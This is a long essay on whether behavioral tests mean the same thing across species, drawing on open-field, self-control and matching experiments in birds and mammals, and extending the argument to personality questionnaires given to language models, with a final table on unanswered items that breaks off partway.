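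The same ambiguity affects tests of adult hens. Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Application of open field, tonic immobility, and attention bias tests to hens*, compared 31 free-range hens that stayed in the shed with 36 that went outside every day. Each hen spent five minutes alone in an arena. The indoor hens waited an average of 254 seconds before their first step, and the outdoor hens waited 182. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the indoor hens were more fearful, but under the compromise model they could also have been less motivated to rejoin the flock.

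Other results from the same hens favor fear as the explanation. The two groups did not differ in how soon or how often they called, as they might have if one group needed company less. In a later test with grain in the arena, 13 of 28 indoor hens never ate, compared with 6 of 34 outdoor hens, though the outdoor hens may have been hungrier. However, the groups did not differ in a test of tonic immobility, in which the experimenter turns a bird on its back and times how long it lies still.

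### Why female chicks move sooner

Several studies had found that male chicks move and call less than females in an open field. Two of the researchers, Jones and Faure, concluded that males are more fearful, but that the difference may disappear when both sexes are very frightened. Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1988), in *Open-field behavior of young chicks (Gallus gallus)*, thought that females might instead have a stronger need for company.

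In one experiment, researchers tested 60 ten-day-old chicks, half of which had spent the previous two days alone, able to hear other chicks but not see them. Among chicks that came straight from a group, males took longer than females to start walking. Among chicks used to being alone, the sexes did not differ. If males were simply more afraid of the arena, the difference should have remained after two days alone.

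Jones and Faure's explanation could still account for this, because two days of isolation might have made all the chicks too frightened for a sex difference to show. Vallortigara and Zanforlin then tested 40 more chicks from groups, half with a person visible about a meter away and half with the person hidden behind a one-way screen. Chicks of both sexes waited much longer when the person was visible, but males still waited longer than females. Greater fear therefore did not remove the sex difference, whereas a reduced need for company did.

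The argument depends partly on a null result. With ten chicks of each sex in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the size of the sex difference. Still, the two manipulations together give much better evidence than either alone.

*Individual or paired exposure of domestic chicks to an open field* (Jones and Merry, 1988) reports that chicks have more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood when separated from their companions. An isolated chick that walks about is therefore probably not relaxed.

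### Two mouse species with and without a shelter

An empty arena lacks shelter as well as companions. Monarca, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that adding a shelter to an open field test affected two mouse species differently. They caught 28 house mice (*Mus musculus*) in stables and feed stores in Lisbon, and 28 Algerian mice (*Mus spretus*) in a nature park about 30 km away. House mice live in large family groups around people. Algerian mice live in shrubland and open fields, at lower densities and in smaller groups.

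The arena was 80 cm square. One version had a half-tube of translucent red plastic in the center as a shelter, and the other had only a flat white square there. Each mouse in the experimental groups spent ten minutes in each version, a week apart, and half of them had the shelter first. Control mice never entered the arena. Immediately after each test, the researchers took blood and measured cortisol, a stress hormone.

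With the shelter, both species explored more of the arena and froze less. They still traveled more along the walls than in the open, but the difference was smaller. The researchers compared the shelter's effect between the species on six behaviors and found no significant difference in any of them. Judging by behavior alone, one would think the shelter had calmed both species.

The hormone results were different. The table gives estimates for female mice, calculated from the coefficients of Monarca and colleagues' statistical model. Estimates for males were slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

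| Cortisol (ng/ml) | House mouse | Algerian mouse |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Arena with shelter | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Arena without shelter | 17.4 | 16.0 |

The empty arena raised cortisol about equally in the two species. Adding a shelter eliminated the increase in Algerian mice, but house mice still had about five times as much cortisol as untested house mice. Their estimated level was somewhat lower with the shelter than without it, but Monarca and colleagues do not count this as a reduction. A laboratory using only the empty arena would find the species similarly stressed, while one using only the sheltered arena would find a large difference between them.

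One reason may be that the shelter served different purposes for the two species. The researchers several times saw house mice climb on top of it, rear up and jump off, which the Algerian mice never did. House mice living around people often use walls and beams, so they may have treated the shelter partly as a lookout. House mice also scored higher for time at the shelter, but this score is hard to interpret because it counts both hiding inside and standing on top.

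Another explanation from Monarca and colleagues is that house mice suffer more from being alone. All the mice, including the controls, lived alone during the experiment, and a shelter can't replace a group. But the control house mice had about as little cortisol as the control Algerian mice, so living alone did not by itself keep their cortisol high. Isolation might still matter when combined with a strange place. Testing house mice with a companion, as Suarez and Gallup tested chicks, would show whether it does.

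A third possibility is that cortisol measures different things in the two species. Monarca and colleagues suggest that house mice cope actively with a changing environment and may benefit from a hormone that prepares them for action. House mice jumped about five times per test and Algerian mice once or twice, so exertion may also have affected their cortisol levels. The main stress hormone in house mice is corticosterone, but the researchers measured cortisol because it may respond faster to sudden stress. A hormone level has its own intercept and loading, as freezing does, and nobody has shown that these are equal in the two species.

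Other measures conflict as well. Algerian mice groomed more, which many researchers take as a sign of stress, although they had less cortisol when a shelter was present. Freezing was not repeatable, so a mouse that froze for a long time in one test was no more likely than others to do so in the other. Monarca and colleagues suggest that a mouse may stop moving because it is afraid or because it is paying attention to something nearby.

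### A burrowing animal on a bare surface

The tuco-tuco *Ctenomys talarum*, a rodent from the coastal grasslands of Argentina, is a harder case. It weighs up to about 220 g and lives alone in a tunnel system that it defends against other tuco-tucos. It reaches new patches of plants by digging toward them and comes to the surface only briefly, to look for food or move to a new place.

A tuco-tuco tested alone loses no companionship, since another male is more likely to be a danger than a comfort. It does lose nearly all its cover. For a mouse, an open field is a more exposed version of the places it uses every night. For a tuco-tuco, it is the kind of place it normally visits only briefly, where birds and ground predators can catch it. On a hard floor it also can't dig, which is its usual way of getting around. Bright light may add to the danger, or it may matter little, because the animal's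 activity has no regular daily rhythm.

In *Personality underground*, Fanjul and Zenuto (2020) let each of 21 wild-caught males settle for an hour in a box covered with black cloth, with bedding from its own cage, instead of putting it straight into the open. A hole then led from the box into a bare arena of dark plastic, one meter square, and the animal could go in and out freely. The ten-minute test began when the animal first entered the arena. Some males came out after five seconds, while others waited as long as the 30-minute limit.

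In this test, unlike the usual one, the animal chose when to leave cover, so time in the arena partly measures its willingness to come out. That time can still mean several things. A male that walks a long way may be exploring, looking for somewhere to dig, or patrolling as he would his tunnels. Rearing is also ambiguous. Researchers usually take it as exploration, but Fanjul and Zenuto suggest that in an animal that lives underground it may also show anxiety about open space.

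They repeated the tests 35 days later to find out whether individual differences last. Each round also included a meeting with another male behind wire mesh and a second visit to the arena with a cloth that smelled of cat. Of the 27 behaviors they recorded, 15 were stable, meaning that males who scored high in the first round tended to score high in the second. The correlation between rounds was 0.70 for total time in the arena, 0.56 for distance traveled and 0.54 for time in the center. Distance traveled with the cat smell correlated at 0.91 with distance traveled without it.

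These numbers are good evidence that male tuco-tucos differ from one another in lasting ways, at least over five weeks, though 21 animals is a small sample. They do not show which trait differs. Suppose a score depends on fear, t, and on some other lasting trait, u, such as how much an animal moves in general. If the two traits are unrelated and neither changes between tests, the expected correlation between the two rounds is

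r = (b²·Var(t) + c²·Var(u)) / (b²·Var(t) + c²·Var(u) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, or how widely the animals differ. If fear contributes 7 units of variance, the other trait 0 and error 3, the correlation is 0.7. If fear contributes 0 and the other trait 7, it is also 0.7. A score can therefore be very stable and have nothing to do with fear.

The intercept a does not appear in the formula either, so stability doesn't depend on the average level. The correlation would be the same whether every tuco-tuco found the arena terrifying or none did. Nor does the 0.91 show that the males ignored the cat, since they could all have walked much less, or much more, and kept the same order.

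Fanjul and Zenuto grouped the stable behaviors with a statistical method that combines correlated measures, and named the largest group "activity". This group accounted for about 63% of the variation and included how long a male waited before coming out of the refuge, which they had listed beforehand as a sign of exploration or boldness. They based the group names on what they know of the animal's life. The names are reasonable, but others would fit the correlations equally well. An experimenter could test whether fear keeps some males in the refuge by putting a low opaque roof over the arena and seeing whether those males then come out.

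## Identical tests or tests adapted to each species

Letting the tuco-tucos walk out of a covered box suited an animal that lives underground, but it made the results hard to compare with those of other studies. Savazza, Merz and Mortelliti (2026) point out in *Measuring Personality in Wild Small Mammals* that an arena with a dark box attached is more like a light/dark test than an ordinary open field.

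Giving every species an identical test may put each one in a different situation. Adapting the test to each species may make the situations similar, but it also puts the scores on different scales, because a second or a centimeter no longer means the same thing for each species.

One of the simplest field tests has both problems. The experimenter walks toward an animal and records the distance at which it flees, treating a longer distance as a sign of more caution. *Animal-friendly behavioral testing in field studies* (Nunes, 2023) reports that some species flee from a person at the same distance as from a predator, while others distinguish between the two. The same walk therefore tests the response to predators in one species and perhaps something milder in another. The experimenter could instead approach each species with a model of its own main predator. Suppose a squirrel then runs from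 a model fox at four meters and a lizard from a model hawk at ten. A hawk arrives faster than a fox, so the extra six meters don't show that the lizard is more cautious.

### The case for a standard procedure

Savazza and colleagues reviewed 133 articles on personality, meaning lasting differences between individuals, in 54 species of wild small mammals. About three quarters of the studies used an open field, but the tests differed widely. For mice and voles alone, the floor area ranged from 1,120 to 14,844 square centimeters. Some tests lasted 30 seconds and others up to four hours. Chipmunks and squirrels weigh 5 to 10 times as much as a mouse or vole, yet their arenas were smaller on average.

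A reader comparing squirrels with voles from these articles couldn't tell whether a difference came from the animals or the boxes. Savazza and colleagues therefore propose a standard. The open field should be a square or rectangular box of opaque plastic, about 4,000 square centimeters for mice and voles, and the test should last five minutes unless a pilot study supports a different length. They recommend measuring boldness by how long an animal takes to leave a shelter and how much it moves when held, and sociability and aggression by its reactions to a mirror and to another animal.

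A fixed procedure also limits what experimenters can do to get the result they expect. Experimenters who can adapt the test to each species can keep changing it until the species passes, and readers may never hear about the versions it failed.

However, the proposed standard is partly a convention. Savazza and colleagues chose the tests largely because many researchers already use them, and they call the recommendation provisional. They also list checks that nobody has yet done properly: comparing nocturnal with day-active species in the open field and light/dark tests, climbing with burrowing species in the raised maze, and social with solitary species in the mirror test. Using a standard box removes differences between laboratories but not these differences between animals.

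Savazza and colleagues think, for example, that a nocturnal animal that grooms a lot in a bright arena may be coping well, while a day-active animal that does so may be anxious. If they are right, *b* in the straight-line equation has opposite signs for the two animals, and a standard arena would only make the error more consistent. They recommend measuring stress hormones alongside grooming. That would help within a species, but the cortisol results from house mice and Algerian mice suggest that hormone levels are also hard to compare between species.

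### Two self-control tasks for 36 species

In a 2014 study led by Evan MacLean, researchers tried the standard approach on a large scale, giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates and other mammals, with a few birds.

In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always under the same one of several cups. The experimenter then moves the food to another cup while the animal watches. An animal that searches under the old cup makes an error, presumably because it couldn't suppress a habit. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. An animal makes an error if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall.

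Species with larger brains in absolute terms, not relative to body size, scored better. Species with broader diets also scored better, particularly among primates, while social group size made little difference. MacLean and his colleagues concluded that bigger brains and more varied diets are linked to the evolution of self-control.

Results from birds soon conflicted with this conclusion. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds performed similarly to great apes, although their brains are much smaller. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reported strong self-control in a songbird with an even smaller brain. A reanalysis that included more birds suggested that the number of neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, might predict success better than brain volume, because neurons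 are more densely packed in birds than in mammals.

Parrots were a good test of that idea, since they have about as many of these neurons as crows. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) gave the cylinder task to 38 parrots of four species. The parrots scored 45% on average, compared with 96% for ravens and their relatives in earlier work.

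However, the rules counted any touch of the tube as an error, and the researchers noticed that some parrots touched it well away from the food, possibly by accident or to explore it rather than to grab the food. The researchers rescored the trials, counting an error only when the first touch landed on the third of the tube that held the food.

| Species | Correct if every touch is an error | Correct if only touches toward the food are errors |
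|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | 34% | 35% |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33% | 36% |
| Blue-throated macaw | 51% | 67% |
| Great green macaw | 59% | 77% |
| All parrots | 45% | 57% |

Rescoring widened the gap between great green macaws and African greys from 25 percentage points to 42. So using the same scoring rule for every species penalized some more than others, because the rule also counted touches that probably had nothing to do with self-control. Even after rescoring, the parrots as a group did much worse than the ravens, since 57% is still far below the ravens' score. The parrots also improved over their ten trials, some species faster than others, so an average over all the trials reflects both restraint and speed of learning.

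The cylinder task wasn't strictly identical across species either. Kabadayi and colleagues followed a rule from MacLean's study that an animal must be able to put its head into the tube but not its whole body, so they built tubes from 10 to 15 cm long to suit each parrot. This seems a sensible adaptation, because it changes the size of the tube but not how responses are scored as right or wrong.

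Another objection is that the cylinder task does not measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"*, a 2015 paper, praises the size of the data set but denies that it gives insight into how self-control evolved. Many researchers reserve "self-control" for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, and call the ability to stop a useless movement "motor self-regulation". Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, so they should have done much better on the cylinder task if it measured the same ability.

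*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that only anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) did better than chance on the A-not-B task, and concluded that they alone have this kind of self-control. This conclusion seems too strong. Judging by the statistics, the bird result rests on three species and the rodent result on one, so failing to beat chance is weak evidence that birds and rodents lack it. The reanalysis also notes that the link MacLean found between brain size and score was significant in the anthropoids but not in the other mammals.

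That may mean brain size matters for restraint only in monkeys and apes. Or the tasks may present roughly the same problem to animals with similar eyes and hands but a less similar one to a parrot or a squirrel, so that noise in the scores hides a real relation between brain size and restraint. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. The finding about diet is also uncertain. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, cites a study of common pheasants in which birds that did worse on the cylinder and similar tasks had wider diets, the reverse of the pattern across species.

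### The case for adapting the test

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that giving every species the same task is a mistake when the task isn't equally relevant to each. More broadly, they argue that there is not "one cognition", because mental skills evolve separately in response to particular problems. Dogs, for example, are very good at understanding human gestures but cooperate poorly with each other. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but don't stand out in social learning. Many theories assume instead that mental skills go together, as they roughly do in humans, so that species can be ranked from less to more intelligent.

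The best example in favor of adapted tests concerns whether chimpanzees know what others can see. In early experiments, chimpanzees had to beg for food from people and showed little sign of knowing which person could see them. Competing for food is normal for a chimpanzee, unlike begging from humans. When researchers made two chimpanzees compete, the animals took account of what their rival could see and what it had seen earlier.

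The ranking of species can also change with a detail of the task. Researchers offered animals two plates of identical food and took one plate away if the animal ate from the other first. The best strategy is to eat from the temporary plate and then from the permanent one. Cleaner fish did better than chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys. The task resembled how these fish normally feed, at cleaning stations where some of their client fish are residents and others are visitors. But the capuchins learned it readily when the experimenters hid the reward and colored the food instead of the plates. Rats and pigeons could solve it when 20 seconds passed between the choice and the outcome.

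The choice of reward raises the same problem for self-control tasks. Bräuer and colleagues report that people were far less patient when waiting for food than when waiting for money. Orangutans did better than chimpanzees in tests of inhibition, which may be because chimpanzees compete harder for food in the wild and find it more tempting. If so, using the same food reward for both species makes the test harder for chimpanzees.

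Bräuer and colleagues recommend that researchers start with detailed knowledge of a species' natural behavior and present tasks through the sense it relies on, such as smell for dogs. This is good advice for finding out what an animal can do, but it isn't enough for comparing two species. Although capuchins could learn the plate task after researchers changed it, we can't conclude that they are as good at it as cleaner fish, because nobody knows how much easier the new version was.

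Researchers also have more reason to adapt a test for a species that fails than for one that passes. A species that passes on the first attempt rarely gets a harder or less natural version. Adapted tests will therefore tend to make species look more alike than they are.

Animals can still fail a test adapted to their species. In another competitive task, chimpanzees could tell what their rival knew but not what it believed. But later eye-tracking studies suggest that chimpanzees may have some grasp of false beliefs.

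### Bitterman's control by systematic variation

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a way to avoid choosing between identical and adapted tests. He studied learning, not fear, but the problem is the same. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), he asks how anyone could make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or make food pellets as appealing to a rat as worms are to a goldfish. He suggested varying these conditions within each species instead of trying to equate them across species.

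He illustrates the method with a puzzling result about rewards. Rats that received food on only half of their training trials usually keep responding for longer once the food stops than rats that received it on every trial. Among African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, those that had received food on every trial kept responding for longer.

Rats and fish might differ in how they learn, or the fish might have been more or less hungry than the rats. To check, the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. At each level, they compared fish rewarded every time with fish rewarded only some of the time. The fish rewarded every time persisted longer at both levels, so Bitterman considers it unlikely that hunger explains the difference from rats. The experimenter then tests other possible explanations in the same way, such as the appeal of the reward or the effort the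 response requires.

An advantage of this method is that researchers don't need to know how a fish's hunger compares with a rat's. If the fish's hunger ranged from below the level that matched the rats' to above it, the difference between the species was present on both sides of that level. The argument fails if even the least hungry fish was hungrier than any rat. Two hunger levels also cover little of the range. Varying the rats' hunger as well makes an overlap more likely.

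Systematic variation requires many animals, because the suspected factors may interact and so have to be tested in combination. Five factors at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and testing eight animals in each would take 1,944 animals per species.

Bitterman suggests several ways to limit the number of factors an experimenter has to vary. One is to concentrate on factors known to matter in the species that shows the effect. For example, rats work less hard for a poor reward if they have previously had a better one, whereas goldfish that went from 40 worms to four carried on as before. Rats may not show this effect when they aren't very hungry, or when a long time passes between the two rewards. An experimenter would therefore vary hunger and the time between rewards in goldfish before concluding that they lack the effect.

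Evolutionary relationships can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If rats and monkeys show an effect, and goldfish and pigeons fail to show it after intensive research, then researchers need less evidence to conclude that turtles lack it too. This inference could be wrong because, as Bitterman acknowledges, a lineage can lose an ability or evolve it independently.

In general, the wider the range of conditions under which an effect appears in one species and fails to appear in another, the more plausible it is that the second species lacks it. For example, rats that get extra training on a choice sometimes learn the reverse choice more easily, but most attempts to find this effect fail even in rats, so two failures in fish tell us very little.

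The method is still in use. *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (Abramson, 2023) teaches it as a way of weighing rival explanations. The contrast series in the deer mice and the experiments that gave chicks a companion worked on the same principle.

### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail claimed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, which he called the null hypothesis. He argued that when one species fails where another succeeds, the reason may always be what Bitterman called a "contextual variable". This is a feature of the test, such as hunger or the effort of responding, that affects the score without being part of the ability under study. Macphail wrote that "There is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables", so even after an experimenter has excluded hunger, reward and effort, another variable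 could still explain the difference. Bitterman had raised the same worry in 1965.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a case that fits Macphail's argument well. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then chooses which of two other shapes matches it. An animal that has learned the idea of "same" should also succeed with shapes it has never seen. Monkeys succeeded with new shapes quite easily, but for years pigeons mostly failed.

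Then researchers found that pigeons could do it if they had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared, instead of once or not at all. Without the extra pecks, pigeons probably treat the sample and the two choices as one picture and memorize which side to peck for each picture. A later group that trained with two stimuli failed even with 20 pecks, while another group that trained with three succeeded.

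The number of pictures to memorize with *n* stimuli is

2 × *n* × (*n* − 1)

because the sample can be any of the *n* stimuli, the wrong choice any of the others, and the correct answer can be on the left or the right. Two stimuli give 4 pictures and three give 12. Memorizing 12 is presumably harder than learning the rule.

With these changes, pigeons did as well on new stimuli as monkeys had done with simpler training. Both species also failed to match two new shapes after training that included a color. This shared failure is better evidence of similarity than the shared success, because the researchers had adjusted the pigeons' training to produce the success but not the failure.

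Most of the published commentaries on Macphail's proposal were negative. Several objected that "intelligence" has no agreed definition, so nobody can say whether species have equal amounts of it. Colombo and Scarf accept this objection and compare specific abilities instead. They agree with Macphail that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in kind, but think these species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears.

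Which species needs an adjusted test seems to depend on which procedure the experimenters started with. The adjustments for pigeons change a procedure that already worked for monkeys. If researchers had started with a task designed for pigeons, monkeys might have needed the adjustments instead.

Colombo and Scarf answer the objection that the list of contextual variables is endless by arguing that some matter more than others. Few people would attribute a difference between two species to a small difference in stimulus size, but an apparatus that prevents an animal from seeing the stimuli properly is a plausible cause. This reply is reasonable, but their own example weakens it. By their account, training with two stimuli instead of three seemed unimportant, yet it determined the result.

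Bitterman's reply is more persuasive. He claims only that an ability's absence becomes more plausible as the ability fails to appear under a wider range of conditions, not that its absence can be proved. Most scientific claims that something doesn't exist have this form.

Macphail's argument also applies to his own conclusion that species are the same. If an unnoticed condition can make two equal species look different, it can also hide a real difference, so finding no difference is no more reliable than finding one. A long list of possible confounds is therefore a reason to withhold judgment.

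### Checking a test inside one species

A researcher can study what a score means in one species before asking whether it means the same thing in another. Researchers did this with common mynas, a bird introduced to Australia. They gave the mynas an open-field test, which for birds usually takes place in a novel cage, and a set of independent assays intended to measure exploration and related traits.

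If an open-field score measures exploration, it should agree with other measures of exploration (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other traits, such as shyness (discriminant validity). A score that agreed with measures of every trait would be no better as a measure of exploration than one that agreed with none.

The test was partly valid. How thoroughly a bird examined the space and objects in the cage reflected its tendency to explore. How long it waited before entering reflected shyness, although many researchers had used it to measure exploration. Savazza and colleagues also treat the time an animal takes to emerge from a shelter as a measure of boldness, not exploration, so the myna results support the proposed standard for small mammals on this point. Averaging the two scores from the cage would have mixed two traits.

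Such checks can also fail. In another experiment, researchers compared the classic exploration test with a new arena of eight large rooms joined by corridors. Individuals behaved consistently in the new arena, within and between years. But their scores in the two tests were unrelated, so at least one wasn't measuring a general tendency to explore.

Validating a test within one species, such as mynas, lets a researcher tell which birds explore more than others, but not how many seconds of inspection in a myna equal a given number in a mouse. This is because the agreement between two tests stays the same if every bird's score doubles. The checks have to be repeated in the other species, and even then they show only that each species' test measures exploration.

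### What each method allows

Comparing the means of two species, as in "species A is more anxious than species B", requires scalar invariance, the strictest condition. Using an identical procedure doesn't ensure it, and none of the comparisons between species described so far has established it for fear or anxiety.

Varying the test conditions systematically supports a more modest comparison. For example, a researcher could measure how long two species spend in the center of the same arena at three light levels.

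| Light | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | 60 s | 40 s |
| Medium | 40 s | 40 s |
| Bright | 20 s | 40 s |

Three laboratories that each used a different light level would disagree about which species is more anxious. A researcher with the whole table can conclude that, over this range, light keeps species A, but not species B, out of the center. That would hold even if species B always spent 30 seconds longer in the center for some unrelated reason. The researcher would need another test, such as giving an anti-anxiety drug, to tell whether the light frightens species A or only makes it rest at the edge.

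The direction of a change is also safer to compare than its size. As with the invented drug trial, comparing sizes is fair only if the loading *b* is equal in both species, and usually nobody knows whether it is. *What Should Comparative Psychology Compare?* (Innis and Staddon, 1989) recommends comparing the mechanisms behind behavior instead of the performances. Comparing how scores respond to a change in conditions comes closer to this than comparing the scores themselves.

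If each adapted test has been checked within its own species, a researcher can use the tests to say that both species have a trait or ability, and to ask whether it has similar causes or consequences in each, such as whether bolder individuals survive longer in both. The tests cannot show which species has more of the trait or ability.

Researchers can't put different species on one scale by expressing each animal's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for its own species. This sets the average of every species to zero, which removes the difference in averages that the researchers wanted to measure.

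If nobody has validated a test in one of the species or varied the conditions, a difference in scores shows a difference in behavior but not in the construct. The behavioral difference can still be worth reporting. For example, house mice climbed onto the shelter and jumped off while Algerian mice did not, and that observation holds regardless of how either species felt about the arena.

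## Training history and how language models answer the same questionnaire

A language model is a program that its developer first trains to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code (pretraining). Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a set manner and rules about what to refuse. Researchers now give these assistants questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and compare the scores of models from different companies. But an identical procedure may not be the same test for two models, which is the difficulty Bitterman had with rats and goldfish.

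### From ecology to training history

The argument that extends the animal cases to models has four steps:

1. What a subject does in a test depends on what the test situation is to that subject.
2. What a questionnaire item is to a language model depends on how its developer trained it.
3. Developers train their models differently.
4. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in the trait, and two models with the same trait may differ in score.

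The animal experiments support the claim about test situations. A black floor hides a dark fish and exposes a pale one, so the two face different choices in the same tank.

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the respondent would rather make new friends at a party or chat with old ones. A person's answer is some evidence of extraversion. A model may also pick an option, or it may reply that an AI assistant can't attend parties. Xie and colleagues attribute such replies to training that rewards objective and neutral answers. If a model has a strong habit of replying this way, the party question mostly measures that habit.

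A model's answer depends on its training, the instructions, and earlier questions in the conversation. How it reacts to an instruction is also a result of training.

Developers train their models differently, in ways that could change a score. They pretrain on different mixes of text, so the words in a questionnaire item may have different associations in each model. In post-training, each company decides which replies to reward and which requests the model should refuse. One company's rules may discourage any opinion about race, while another's allow a mild one. Companies also put different amounts of effort into languages other than English, so a translated questionnaire may resemble one model's training text more than another's.

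Models also receive the same text in different forms, because developers differ in how they divide it into tokens, the chunks of often co-occurring characters that a model processes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that "100" and "99" are usually single tokens, which causes errors in sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Dividing the digits from right to left instead greatly improves the answers. The closest animal parallel is that the same lamp is brighter to an albino rodent than to a pigmented one. Tokenization probably matters less for a questionnaire in ordinary words than for arithmetic.

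Many standard questionnaires are on the web, so a model may have seen them in training and learned what a well-adjusted respondent would answer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reworded the items of three questionnaires partly to guard against this. Most models' answers changed no more than those of 150 people who took both versions. This suggests that the models weren't reciting answers to the exact wording, though a model could still recognize a paraphrase.

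In the equation x = a + b·t + error, training can change *a*, *b* or both. If one developer rewards modest replies, its model may score lower on an item about being inventive than an equally inventive model from another developer, whatever their level of inventiveness. Comparing the averages of two models then requires scalar invariance, as it does for two species.

### How far the analogy holds

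Model families have more in common than a mouse and a hen do, because their developers train them on much of the same web text. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that one public ranking listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few pretrained ones. Shared text makes it more likely that an item means roughly the same thing to every model, but it doesn't make *a* and *b* equal. The two deer mice are sister species, yet their escape thresholds differ. Post-training, which comes after the shared text, can also shift how a model answers questions about itself.

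Developers also train newer models partly on text that other models wrote, which should make families more alike, at least in how they phrase answers about themselves. But a model that has copied another's self-descriptions will get a similar score even if it behaves differently when a user asks it to do something. Equal scores could therefore become more common without being better evidence that the models behave alike.

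Versions within one model family may differ more than families do. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed clearly in conscientiousness, emotional stability and several moral scales. This is consistent with the claim that training shapes the answers, since Flash-Lite has its own training history. But a developer's name is a poor substitute for a species name, and a score from one version may not carry over to the next. Zebrafish pose a similar problem, because larvae and adults prefer opposite sides of a light/dark tank.

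The most serious objection to this analogy is that language models have no evolved needs. Mice evolved under predation by owls, so biologists have reason to expect fear in mice and a rough idea of what will trigger it. Researchers have no comparable reason to expect extraversion or anxiety in a model. Developers' training choices take the place of ecology in the analogy, but outsiders often know less about those choices than biologists know about a mouse's habitat. The analogy is therefore less useful for predicting whether a score will be misleadingly high or low. It still gives a reason for caution, and the objection adds another. Without an independent reason to think two models have a trait, there is little reason to treat their scores as amounts of it.

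### Methods borrowed from animal research

Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI researchers make the same two errors as early animal psychologists. One is to conclude that a subject lacks an ability when the test kept it from showing that ability. In early studies, dogs failed to find a treat after an experimenter moved it out of sight inside a container, and researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs were following the container instead of the treat, and other tasks suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

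The opposite error is to credit an ability that isn't there. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof, but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to image-recognition programs whose accuracy can collapse when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, propose five principles for testing language models. An earlier draft, *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, explains them with animal experiments:

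- Researchers should design control conditions as if trying to refute their own conclusion. Chimpanzees in one study matched a shape to a sample more than 90% of the time, but controls revealed that they had memorized 17 separate rules instead of learning to match.
- They should vary the stimuli. To test whether macaques respond to the number of dots, experimenters used seven sets of pictures to exclude cues such as the size of the dots or the total dark area.
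- They should study how a subject fails as well as how often.
- They should keep claims about behavior separate from claims about its cause. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practice on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because they don't know whether the adults understand what the pups know.
- They should "meet the organism where it is", so that a subject doesn't fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as fear of new objects or poor eyesight.

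The advice about controls and varied stimuli applies directly to questionnaires. For example, an experimenter can reverse the order of the answers to check whether a model is choosing by position. The draft suggests careful prompt design, but tailoring the prompt to each model may be less helpful for comparisons because it has the same drawback as adapting a test to each species.

The draft also covers the view that language models depend so heavily on text and computing power that methods for studying animals won't help. Its answer is that these methods already work for animals that are very different from one another. That is a good argument for the general principles, but it doesn't show that any particular construct applies to language models.

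In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) are most concerned that researchers hold models to human standards without justification. They describe two forms of this bias. Auxiliary oversight means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. An animal, for instance, may fail the mirror test of self-recognition only because it doesn't care about removing the mark an experimenter put on it. Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer differently from how a person would.

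One of their examples of auxiliary oversight is a comparison in which people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Their examples involve abilities, but a questionnaire also requires the model to report on its own behavior. Millière and Rathkopf cite work that separates a model's grammatical ability from its ability to report grammatical judgments. Researchers either asked a model which of two sentences was better or checked which one it assigned the higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gave better results. Similarly, a model might be cautious in its replies to users but do badly at reporting that it is cautious.

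### Refusals

Xie and colleagues collected 21 questionnaires with 777 questions and gave them to six models. Without additional instruction, the models gave valid answers to 70% of the questions on average, ranging from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0.

Shao and colleagues also recorded which questions went unanswered. They put 157 questions to nine models in Chinese and English, five times in each language. If a reply contained no valid answer, they asked again, up to five times in all. Even so, 13% of the questions remained unanswered. The table compares the two studies for the developers they have in common.

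| Developer | Unanswered in Xie and colleagues' study | Unanswered in Shao and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50% | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, about 3% each |
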